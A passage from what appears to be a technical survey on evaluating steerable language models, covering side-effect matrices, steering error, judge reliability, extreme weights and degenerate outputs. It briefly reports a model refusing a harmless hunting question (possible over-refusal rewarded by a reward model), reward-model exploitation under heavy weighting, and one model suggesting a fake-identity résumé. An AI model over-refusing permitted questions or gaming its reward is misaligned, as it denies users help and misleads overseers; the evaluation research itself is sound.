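The humor weight affects accuracy but not length. Training doubled the length at every weight, and an evaluator who looked only at changes over the sweep would miss this. Tsoi and Dönmez found a similar shift on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. Their models scored below the starting model on honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following at every weight, even when the objective being scored had 90% of the weight, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't easily explain the drop.

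Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give a good procedure for building such a matrix, although they steered activations rather than preference weights. They measured how steering toward each of about 50 behaviors affected 67 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 96 prompts covered six kinds of situation, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a side effect on refusals can't appear if no prompt invites a refusal. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, and they fitted a line for each prompt relating each behavior's score to steering strength. Each entry in the matrix is the average slope over prompts for one steered behavior and one scored behavior.

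With 66 other behaviors in each row, a 5% significance threshold would produce about three false side effects per row. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the entries that pass. They also rebuilt the matrix from two separate sets of prompts, and the entries had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

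The full procedure takes about 128,000 answers per model. A steerable model with three objectives would need 5,760 for the same prompts, with five weights per row and four answers at each weight. As with the requested objectives, the evaluator should report the change at each step as well as the slope.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs that Ong and colleagues tested had a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Many of these side effects were versions of the same change. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. An evaluator who finds 30 side effects may therefore have far fewer problems to fix.

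The effects were often asymmetric, so measuring the effect in one direction doesn't reveal the effect in the other. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cho and colleagues found the same asymmetry with prompts. Asking for expertise gave a 66% win rate on efficiency, whereas asking for efficiency gave only a 35% win rate on expertise.

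Side effects are worth reporting in separate columns rather than as one average score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects on two Gemma-2 models and found that the ranking of steering methods changed from one side effect to another. An average would also let an improvement in spelling cancel a loss of accuracy.

There appears to be no published response matrix this broad for a model that takes preference weights. Evidence on recent models is also limited. The newest model Cho and colleagues tested was GPT-5-mini, from 2025, and prompting it for one style had only weak effects on other qualities in task-oriented conversations. The strong side effects in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may therefore poorly predict those in larger models.

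### Attributes nobody listed

A response matrix can include only attributes that someone thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to suggest the missing ones. Their method compares two models in four steps:

1. It groups prompts by topic and has both models answer the same prompts.
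2. For each group, another language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes one difference in words.
3. A judge reads this description and a series of new answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each one fits one model or the other.
4. A statistical test, again with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, keeps only the descriptions that help the judge tell the models apart.

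To test the method, Pope and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt each of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without a persona. In every run, the method found the persona from at least one group of prompts about something else, and on average from 65% of such groups. Descriptions that missed the persona usually identified a related but vaguer trait. They still separated the models well, so a description can pass the test without identifying what changed.

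For a steerable model, an evaluator could compare the two ends of a sweep. Most descriptions would presumably be about the requested change, such as "the second set has more jokes". To reduce this problem, the evaluator could compare only answers with similar humor and helpfulness scores, though this leaves fewer pairs. Comparing one end with the starting model would also reveal changes that training made at every weight. Small changes are harder to find this way. When Pope and colleagues tested a model with a few edited facts, only 41 of 135 descriptions from their largest set of prompts passed, compared with 108 for a model retrained on another model's reasoning.

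### Steering error and its two parts

When the user asks for specific attribute levels, one distance can measure both the requested and the unrequested changes. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a text as a point in *attribute space*, with one dimension per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. In a rewriting request, the source text is at z₀, the user's target is at z\*, and the model's output is at ẑ. If the user didn't ask to change an attribute, its target is its value in the source text.

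The *steering error* is the distance between target and output, ‖z\* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

- *Miscalibration* is the size of the error along the request, divided by the requested movement ‖z\* − z₀‖.
- *Orthogonality* is the size of the error across the request, divided by the observed movement ‖ẑ − z₀‖. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

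Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.6. It falls short by 0.1 in difficulty and adds 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. The requested movement was 0.4, which gives a miscalibration of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The output moved by √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, which gives an orthogonality of 0.2/0.36 = 0.55.

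Other outputs for the same request show how the measures behave.

| Output (difficulty, formality) | What happened | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.60) | Most of the request, plus extra formality | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| (0.70, 0.60) | All of the request, plus the same extra formality | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| (0.31, 0.42) | Almost no change | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
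| (0.30, 0.40) | An exact copy of the source | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.10, 0.40) | The opposite of the request | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 |

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual movement, so it ignores distance. An output that barely moves can get a terrible score for a drift of 0.02, while one that moves exactly backward gets a perfect 0. For an output that copies the input, the formula gives 0/0, which Chang and colleagues evidently count as 0. The plain distance that unrequested attributes moved is therefore worth reporting alongside orthogonality. Miscalibration also needs its sign, because without it, outputs with difficulties of 0.6 and 0.8 would both get 0.25.

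Orthogonality can also be high when no unrequested attribute has changed. If a user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, and the model changes only the difficulty, its movement is 45° off the requested direction and its orthogonality is 0.71. The model has missed part of the request without causing a side effect. An evaluator can distinguish missed requests from side effects by computing the error separately for requested and unrequested attributes.

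The framework can cover attributes outside the trade-off, even though relative weights don't set a target point. An evaluator can measure length, tone or reading difficulty at a reference setting, such as equal weights, use that value as the target, and measure how far outputs drift from it as the weights change.

### How well language models hit the targets

Chang and colleagues built a test of 2,048 requests, 32 for each of 64 source texts. The texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps. Fixed rules scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request specified changes of between 0.1 and 0.7 in three of these attributes and left the fourth alone.

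The texts and targets were chosen to cover the attribute space about evenly. Test sets built from real chats contain many requests for something "more formal and longer" and few for something "more formal but shorter", so a model can do well on them by following common associations between attributes. The prompts described each change in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5.

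To avoid penalizing models for the vagueness of these words, Chang and colleagues rounded requested and actual changes using the same set of ranges before scoring them. One range boundary is at zero, so a change of 0.01 in an attribute that should have stayed the same may count as much as a change of 0.19.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking attribute levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested, or an angle of about 46° from the requested direction. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91, so the model was better than chance, but not by much. Larger models were better at judging how far to move, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version, but orthogonality hardly improved.

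Chang and colleagues attribute most of the problem to side effects. This may be too strong, because each request called for changes in three of its four attributes, and uneven progress on those three also raises orthogonality.

The evidence is more direct for reading difficulty and formality. When a prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and didn't mention formality, formality tended to rise as well. The median steering error was 0.404 when the goal was to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it was to move them in opposite directions. Models from other families showed a similar gap. Harder texts are often more formal, but the two scores depend on different features, so a writer can change one without changing the other.

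Chang and colleagues also tested whether the link came from the source texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, they predicted each output attribute from the source and the request, then correlated the residuals. Many of these correlations had the opposite sign from those in the source texts, which suggests that the model adds its own links between attributes. But a negative residual correlation would mean that two attributes tend to move in opposite directions, so this check doesn't clearly explain why difficulty and formality rise together.

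### Attempts to reduce side effects

Prompting reduced Llama-3.1-8B's miscalibration more than its orthogonality. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt added specific editing instructions and dropped the instruction to leave everything else unchanged. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt, even those that explicitly said not to change anything else.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N versions and the evaluator keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, Llama-3.1-8B got a median error of 0.404, slightly better than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.429). This shows that the model could produce better answers to the same requests, which helps distinguish side effects from required losses. But reducing error this way takes a lot of computation. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 versions could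 not have brought it below about 0.25.

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on reading difficulty and formality alone, and each request asked for a change in only one of them. Orthogonality here comes entirely from the attribute that should have stayed the same. The table gives means over 1,024 requests about texts that the model hadn't seen in training.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
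|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60% because outputs moved closer to the requested distance. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text gives 0.121 after training, but this appears to be a mistake, since its results table lists that figure for best-of-128.

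Part of the reason is that the untrained model sometimes avoided side effects by copying the source text word for word. It did this in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%), and a copy has an orthogonality of 0. On the texts it did change, its mean orthogonality was about 0.17. The trained model stopped copying and scored 0.16, so the direction of its changes was about as good as before training.

Orthogonality can be a badly misleading measure. A model rewarded for it alone had almost no side effects by this measure, but its miscalibration was 1.463, worse than the 1 that a model would score by copying every text. Any movement along the requested line counts as perfect, so the reward did not favor stopping at the target or even moving toward it.

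Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes, and report that it controlled them more independently. Before training, mean orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 when the attributes were to move together and 0.330 when they were to move apart. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed, but almost entirely because the model got worse at the easier requests. Copying before training may have made the earlier figures misleadingly good, so it's hard to say how much the model really learned to separate the attributes.

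### Rules or judges as scorers

Chang and colleagues scored attributes with fixed formulas so that errors would come from the model under test and not from a faulty scorer. Their reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade,

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in a text, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Anyone can recompute the score and get the same result, but a formula can miss what a reader would notice.

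In one of their examples, the trained model had to make a news story about a talent-show judge much more informal, and it wrote that the judge was "totally getting roasted" on Twitter. Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the text and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, and the text hit its formality target almost exactly. The filler words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. This is a large side effect by the formula and accounts for nearly all the remaining error, although few readers would say that the gossipy version is almost three grades harder.

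A model can also meet a formula's target without doing what the user wanted. To make a story about a party more formal but easier to read, the trained model used longer words and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. The longer words raised the reading grade by about 3.5, and the shorter sentences lowered it by about 3.9. The result may be good writing, but splitting sentences at random would also lower the grade. Even a completely different text could hit the targets, so Chang and colleagues had a language model flag unrelated rewrites and checked the flagged ones by hand.

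Judge models can score qualities that have no formula, such as empathy or expertise, but they make errors. Chang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to judge which of two texts had more of an attribute. Its answers matched the formulas 67% of the time on vocabulary, 73% on reading difficulty and formality, and 84% on length. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. The length prompt used the word "verbose", which doesn't mean quite the same as having more words. Still, a judge whose answers differ from word counts one time in six will probably also make mistakes on vaguer qualities.

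Ong and colleagues had a second judge from a different model family rescore some of their answers, and the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. This shows that the scores are repeatable, but both judges could be making the same mistake, such as treating any long answer as thorough. Cho and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as their only judge for the response matrix, although it was also one of the three models they tested.

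Formulas are better for countable attributes such as length, repetition and sentence structure. For tone, accuracy and expertise, an evaluator needs a judge model, preferably from a different family than the model under test, plus a sample of human ratings. When a formula and a judge give conflicting results for an attribute, reading a few dozen of the affected answers is usually the quickest way to find out why.

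### Length as a side effect and a confounder

Length should have its own column in every response matrix because it can change on its own and also affect other scores. In tests by Cho and colleagues, prompts for an "engaging" or "outgoing" style made answers longer than neutral prompts did over 70% of the time, while prompts for a "concise" or "efficient" style did so less than 21% of the time. Longer answers also tended to win on friendliness and empathy. A change in measured empathy could reflect warmer wording, more words, or a judge that prefers long answers.

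Tsoi and Dönmez ran into this problem with their MODPO models. Almost all of them wrote much longer answers than the starting model, averaging up to about 970 words on UltraFeedback. To see whether length affected the scores, they had the models answer the same prompts again with settings that discourage repetition. Answers became 49% shorter on HelpSteer and 59% shorter on UltraFeedback. The HelpSteer scores barely moved, but on UltraFeedback both objective scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. That is large compared with the gains of 0.08 in helpfulness and 0.07 in correctness reported for one HelpSteer model.

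The way the models generated text therefore caused at least part of the apparent losses of honesty and truthfulness on UltraFeedback. We can't tell whether the new answers were really better or the reward model just penalized repetition, because the wording and content changed along with the length. The paper's measure of repetition can't distinguish these explanations either, because it is the share of answers in which any four-word sequence occurs twice, and almost any answer of 970 words will repeat one. The results also come from single training runs and were scored only by reward models.

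Holding length constant can also remove other features of a response. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared training on short answers in a particular style (a median of 143 characters) with training on long ordinary ones (1,076 characters). A third set of training answers matched the short ones in length but did not have the style rewrite. Only 23.5% of these answers contained hedges, compared with 51.5% of the long ones, and 8.7% contained clarifying questions, compared with 33.7%, because the shorter answers had less room for them. The study could not attribute the model's changes to either style or length alone.

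Statistical adjustment for length has a similar limitation. Suppose that moving weight to helpfulness adds 100 words to the average answer and raises its expertise score by 0.25. Among answers to the same prompt at the same weight, those 100 words longer score 0.20 higher on average. Subtracting that 0.20 leaves 0.05 that length doesn't explain. This is the better estimate if the judge merely likes long answers, but if the extra words contain real expertise, the user gets the full 0.25 and the adjustment removes most of it. An evaluator should report both figures, along with the change in word count.

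However, length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects in the study by Ong and colleagues, even though the main pattern ran from terse to elaborate answers. They use "elaborate" for answers that show more initiative and explain their reasoning in more depth, which word count only partly captures.

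## Testing extreme and out-of-range weights

Most of the tests described so far use weights from the ordinary range. Users will also set controls to their minimum or maximum, and some interfaces accept values beyond those limits. These settings need three separate tests, because a model can pass one and fail the others.

| Setting | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one objective | (1, 0) | The other objective has no influence on the result |
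| Weights near that limit | (0.95, 0.05) | The small weight may have no effect, or the model may treat it as 0 |
| Extrapolated weights | (1.2, −0.2), or a target score above any in the training data | No training example shows what the request means |

Before testing an extrapolated weight, the evaluator has to decide what would count as a faithful response. If the weights define a weighted sum, (1.2, −0.2) on harmlessness and helpfulness favors answers that are harmless but unhelpful. Hardly anyone wants that, and a user who enters these weights probably just wants more harmlessness than (1, 0) delivers. If the weights instead specify a position along the front, the request is meaningless because the front ends at 1. Positive weights with a larger sum are easier to interpret. Under a KL-penalized weighted sum, doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient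 β, so (2, 0) is equivalent to (1, 0) with half the KL penalty.

### What happens to an objective with no weight

At weights of (1, 0), two answers with the same harmlessness score have the same weighted sum, however much they differ in helpfulness. Lee and colleagues point out that an objective with zero weight can therefore "be improved for free". The model with the best weighted sum is guaranteed only to be *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model beats it on both objectives, but another may match it on harmlessness and be more helpful. If every weight is positive, no model can match an exact optimum on one objective and beat it on the other.

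The KL penalty settles such ties by keeping the starting model's odds between the tied responses. Suppose a bare refusal and a refusal with a safe suggestion both score 1 for harmlessness, but the bare refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and the other scores 1. The starting model gives the bare refusal nine times as often. The table shows how often an ideal model would include the suggestion. It uses the two β values that Gupta and colleagues and Lee and colleagues list for their experiments, although their reward scales differ.

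| Weight on helpfulness | β = 0.01 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 15% |

When β is small, a weight of 0.1 is enough to protect helpfulness here, and the damage appears only within the last step of an eleven-point sweep, between (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0). When β is larger, a weight of 0.1 does little to protect it, so (0.9, 0.1) is nearly as bad as (1, 0).

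Training models on only one objective can also affect results at intermediate settings. Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 specialists on one objective each. The specialists scored higher than any other method on their own objective but did poorly on the other. Models merged from them had worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO, which trains on both objectives together.

Gupta and colleagues also print answers to a user who wants to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With most of the weight on harmlessness, MO-ODPO refuses but mentions fines and prison, while two other methods only refuse. With most of the weight on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advises against the plan and lists its risks, while Rewards-in-Context suggests a résumé with a fake name and address, then warns about getting caught. Gupta and colleagues describe both of these last two answers as helpful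 and harmless, which is hard to accept for the Rewards-in-Context answer.

### Is a bare refusal a failure?

Lee and colleagues give a clearer example from MAESTRO, trained on LLaMA-2-7B. The prompt, from BeaverTails, is a question about which animals the user can hunt for fun.

| Weights (harmless, helpful) | MAESTRO's answer |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Lists deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, bear and other game, and calls hunting fun and exciting |
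| (0.5, 0.5) | Gives a similar list, then tells the user to check local laws and get the right licenses |
| (1, 0) | "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." |

One view is that the refusal is correct, because the user gave helpfulness no weight and an answer with no content can't help anyone do harm. Lee and colleagues' prompt describes harmlessness as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content", and some people consider hunting for fun unethical. Lee and colleagues also consider BeaverTails prompts harmful and refusal the right response to them.

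The opposite view is that the refusal gives up helpfulness and gains nothing. Hunting is legal in many places, and it's hard to see what harm the middle answer does. The prompt is also an exception to the general description of BeaverTails as harmful. The harmlessness reward model used to train this policy also gave high scores to refusals of the yogurt question, so it may be rewarding refusal itself.

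Scoring the middle answer and the refusal with both the training reward model and a held-out one would help settle this. If both models score the refusal higher, MAESTRO followed the weights. If only the training model does, that model is probably the problem. If the two answers tie on harmlessness, the loss of helpfulness was avoidable, and a small helpfulness weight might prevent it. Without those scores, the refusal looks like a faithful response to weights that few people would choose on purpose.

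Advice about licenses is useful to a hunter, so the answer at (0.5, 0.5), which includes it, is arguably more helpful than the one at (0, 1), which doesn't. The helpfulness reward model may give little reward for that advice, or this one sample may have left it out by chance.

### Optimizing one reward too hard

Reward models overrate some outputs, and putting all the weight on one reward model removes any check from the others. Suppose the starting model writes a kind of odd text once for every million normal answers. The harmlessness scorer overrates the odd text by 1 point, while the helpfulness scorer rates it the same as normal answers. With β = 0.1, an ideal model multiplies the odds of the odd text by exp(10w), where w is the harmlessness weight.

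| Harmlessness weight | Share of odd text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 77% |

A flaw that is invisible at equal weights can therefore affect one answer in fifty at the limit and most answers beyond it. The training reward would keep rising throughout, so the evaluator especially needs a held-out scorer at these settings. Gupta and colleagues used an independent judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, because a model can exploit the rewards it trains on, but they used it only at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. They measured their results at (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the training rewards alone.

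Models that read weights from the prompt have another problem at extreme weights, because they have to interpret the request. When Lee and colleagues removed the text that explains each objective and kept only the percentages, MAESTRO covered less of the front at the extremes. Evaluators should therefore use the exact prompt format the developers intended. A prefix such as "120% harmless, −20% helpful" is unlike anything in MAESTRO's training, so the model might follow it, ignore it or treat it as 100%.

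### Parameters pushed past their endpoints

When a method merges or edits parameters, an extrapolated weight always produces some model, whether or not that model works. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues, in *MEAV*, trained Mistral-7B to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to avoiding the question. They subtracted the original parameters from the trained ones, which gives an *alignment vector*, and added it back with a coefficient λ:

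θ = θ_original + λ × (θ_trained − θ_original).

Here λ = 0 is the original model and λ = 1 is the trained one. Negative values move the model past the original, away from the trained one. The main test compares three fixed answers to each question, one per level, to find which one the edited model gives the highest average log-probability per token. GPT-4 also sorted a sample of newly written answers into the same levels. The table shows results on medical questions, as expert / generic / avoidance.

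| λ | Highest-probability fixed answer | GPT-4's label for new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% / 0% / 5% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 0 | 75% / 25% / 0% | 90% / 5% / 5% |
| −0.7 | 26% / 44% / 30% | 0% / 60% / 40% |
| −1.2 | 3% / 13% / 84% | 5% / 20% / 75% |

Extrapolation seems to work very well here, and Shahriar and colleagues got similar behavior from Qwen-2.5-3B. But the fixed-answer test can't detect broken text. A model that writes gibberish still gives one of the three answers the highest probability, so the shares add up to 100% however badly the edit has damaged the model. GPT-4 read the generated text, but it also had only three labels to choose from. Its results are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample as small as 20. The simplest improvement would be to report the log-probabilities themselves, since a sharp fall for all three answers would be a warning sign that doesn't show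 up in the ranking.

The negative coefficient also affected answers outside medicine. At −1.2, the medical vector made avoidance the most probable answer to 77% of financial questions and 74% of legal ones. On a general test, the model favored the helpful answer on 49% of prompts, down from 60%.

A safety vector did not reverse in the same way. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the share of prompts where the model favored the safe answer from 53% to 93%. Negative coefficients gave inconsistent results, and the model never became fully unsafe. Shahriar and colleagues note that the safety data had no graded levels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the data did rank unsafe answers below safe ones, and a reversed vector might have been expected to favor the unsafe ones. The vector worked well between 0 and 1, but this did not predict its effect below 0.

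Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups, also has an extrapolation step. Lee and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the released code tunes the extrapolation coefficients on data that overlaps the training set. As with remapping, tuning and testing need separate prompts.

### Target scores that never occur together

Methods that take target scores can fail even when each target is ordinary on its own. Suppose a user asks Rewards-in-Context for scores in the top 5% on both harmlessness and helpfulness. If the scores were independent, 50 of 20,000 training answers would qualify. If they were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.65, about what Lee and colleagues found between their two scorers, the expected number would be less than one. The model would then have to extrapolate, with little or no training data for such an answer.

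Asking for a humor score of 5 when no training answer exceeds 3 is a different test, because the model has not seen that humor score in training. It may return its funniest kind of answer, or it may not connect 5 with humor at all. The evaluator should plot the training answers' scores and mark which requests fall outside their range. Ordinary preference weights need the same check, because Rewards-in-Context converts them into target scores and the user may never see that a target is out of range.

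### Interventions that are too strong

The best evidence on usable ranges comes from experiments that change a model's internal activations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and PubMedQA. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 for all 29 features but dropped sharply outside that range, sometimes so far that the model was unusable.

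General knowledge survives within that range, but control can still be imprecise. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias there raised a measure of age bias by 13% and a measure of gender bias by 10%. The benchmarks were multiple-choice, so they could miss a decline in writing quality.

*AxBench* (2025) scored open-ended answers on fluency, following the instruction and including a target concept. Stronger steering lowered the instruction score with every method. The concept score rose and then fell when the intervention was in an early layer, but mostly kept rising when it was in a later one. A high concept score therefore doesn't show that an intervention is still within its usable range.

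*AxBench* combines its three ratings, each from 0 to 2, with a harmonic mean. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the benchmark to argue that feature steering can beat simpler methods, gives the formula as 3 / (1/instruction + 1/concept + 1/fluency). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating approaches 0, so does the total, so a fluent answer about the right concept can't score well if it ignores the question. But *AxBench* picks the best steering factor separately for each concept, so its headline scores show performance at a well-tuned setting, not the width of the usable range around it.

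Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviors with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, the target trait grew stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell steadily toward zero. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for expressing the trait, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. Across all behaviors, however, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. For one persona, a vector computed from more examples worked at higher coefficients, so the usable range depends on the vector as well as the model.

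*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains what happens when the steering strength, α, is very large. A transformer normalizes its activations before predicting the next token, which removes their overall size but keeps their direction. Suppose two prompts have activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and steering adds α × (0, 1) to each. Ignoring the later layers, the cosine similarity between the two steered activations is −1 at α = 0, 0 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 10. As α grows further, the prompts become indistinguishable and the output depends only on the steering vector.

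The experiments covered eleven models and twelve concepts. Steering toward joy at a strength of 200 made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" some of the most likely next words. As strength increased, a judge model's estimate of how often the concept appeared mostly followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then leveling off. A humor score could therefore stay at its maximum even after the model has stopped answering the question.

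Taimeskhanov and colleagues also find that the loss in next-token prediction grows with the square of the strength near zero, so halving the strength reduces the loss to about a quarter. The loss levels off far from zero. They prove the quadratic growth for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, and all eleven real models showed the U-shape around zero. The loss in Anthropic's flat range may therefore have been too small to detect, especially since its accuracy estimates used only ten samples per question. If so, the edge of a usable range depends on how much loss the evaluator will accept.

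Steering factors from different studies aren't comparable, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) reports the length of the added vector relative to the average activation in the layer where it is added, and tests ratios from 0.05 to 0.5. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, where coherence was already falling. Steering calm prose toward a storm was also easier than the reverse, so an evaluator should test both directions.

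### Finding the usable range

An evaluator can find the usable range of any of these controls by extending the sweep outward:

1. Measure the warning signs below at ordinary settings, such as weights from 0.2 to 0.8, and repeat the runs. The spread of values gives each sign a normal band.
2. Move toward the limit in smaller and smaller steps, such as 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. If the interface accepts extrapolated weights, continue to 1.1, 1.2 and beyond.
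3. Mark the last setting before any sign leaves its band and stays outside it. Test a few settings on either side of that point to locate the edge more precisely.
4. Check the edge on new prompts, in both directions and for each objective.

| Warning sign | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of harmless prompts that the model refuses | Damage to the answers it does give |
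| Repetition | Share of four-word sequences that already occurred in the same answer | Fluent text about the wrong thing |
| Length | Word count, and share of answers that reach the length limit | Broken text of normal length |
| Fluency | A judge's rating, or log-probability under the starting model | Repetitive text, which can have a high probability |
| KL distance | Average log ratio of the new and starting probabilities of the model's own answers | Whether a large change is good or bad |
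| Task accuracy | Questions with known answers, asked at the same setting | Bad writing, if the questions are multiple-choice |
| Link to the prompt | How often a judge can pick out the prompt that an answer belongs to | Relevant answers that are wrong |

No single sign is enough to detect degradation at extreme weights. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Phi-3 Mini toward refusal made it refuse more safe prompts and also lowered its benchmark scores. The model refused none of the benchmark questions, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B made the text less coherent at high coefficients but no longer. A strict length limit can also hide runaway text. Lee and colleagues stopped generation at 128 tokens, which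 makes a model that never finishes look like one that is only wordy.

Some of the signs are expected to change as the weights change. A higher harmlessness weight normally makes a model refuse more dangerous requests, which is why the refusal test uses harmless prompts. KL distance will also rise as a model moves toward one objective, so a value outside its band should prompt a closer look but should not be enough on its own to mark the end of the range.

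An evaluator can compare two controls by holding quality constant. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a target level of coherence and finds the steering coefficient that produces it. The search starts with coefficients from 0 to 10 and repeatedly halves the interval, moving to higher coefficients if the text is more coherent than the target and to lower ones if it isn't. The paper then compares how strongly each method expresses the trait at that level of coherence. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as steering gets stronger, so the evaluator should check this first with a coarse sweep.

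### Reporting degenerate outputs

Beyond the usable range, some answers will be *degenerate*, meaning too repetitive or incoherent to be useful. Evaluators often remove these answers before scoring, which can make a broken control look excellent. Here are invented results for 100 prompts at each of five strengths of a humor intervention.

| Strength | Usable answers | Average humor, usable answers only | Average humor, degenerate answers counted as 0 |
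|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

If the degenerate answers are removed, the humor score rises with each increase in strength and Kendall's tau is 1. Counting them as 0 makes the score peak at a strength of 2 and gives a tau of −0.4. A user who chose a strength of 4 would get a usable joke 4% of the time.

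Even the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 among usable answers may not be due to the increase in strength. The four prompts that still produce usable answers at the highest strength could be requests for jokes, which would have scored 0.95 at any strength. Comparing the same four prompts across all strengths would show whether this is the case, though four are too few for a reliable estimate.

Real experiments have produced counts at least as bad as those in this table. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts and counted an answer as coherent if it scored above 50 out of 100. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, 63 at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5. The paper keeps all 313 prompts in the denominator when reporting steering's success rate, so a low rate at high strength doesn't look high.

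Missing scores can have the same effect as deliberately removing answers. Bas and Novak treated refusals, and answers for which the judge gave no clear number, as missing. This is reasonable when the judge is at fault, but if steering makes answers harder to score, the averages at higher strengths cover a smaller and more selected set of answers.

At each weight setting, an evaluator should report the average over usable answers, the average over all prompts, and the number of usable answers. The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as a degenerate answer, and whoever applies that rule should not know the weights. Scoring degenerate answers as 0 makes sense on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst score. Raw reward scores have no lowest possible value, so a better measure for them is the share of all prompts that get a usable answer above a chosen score, which counts degenerate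 answers as failures.

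## Scoring the set of trade-offs as a whole

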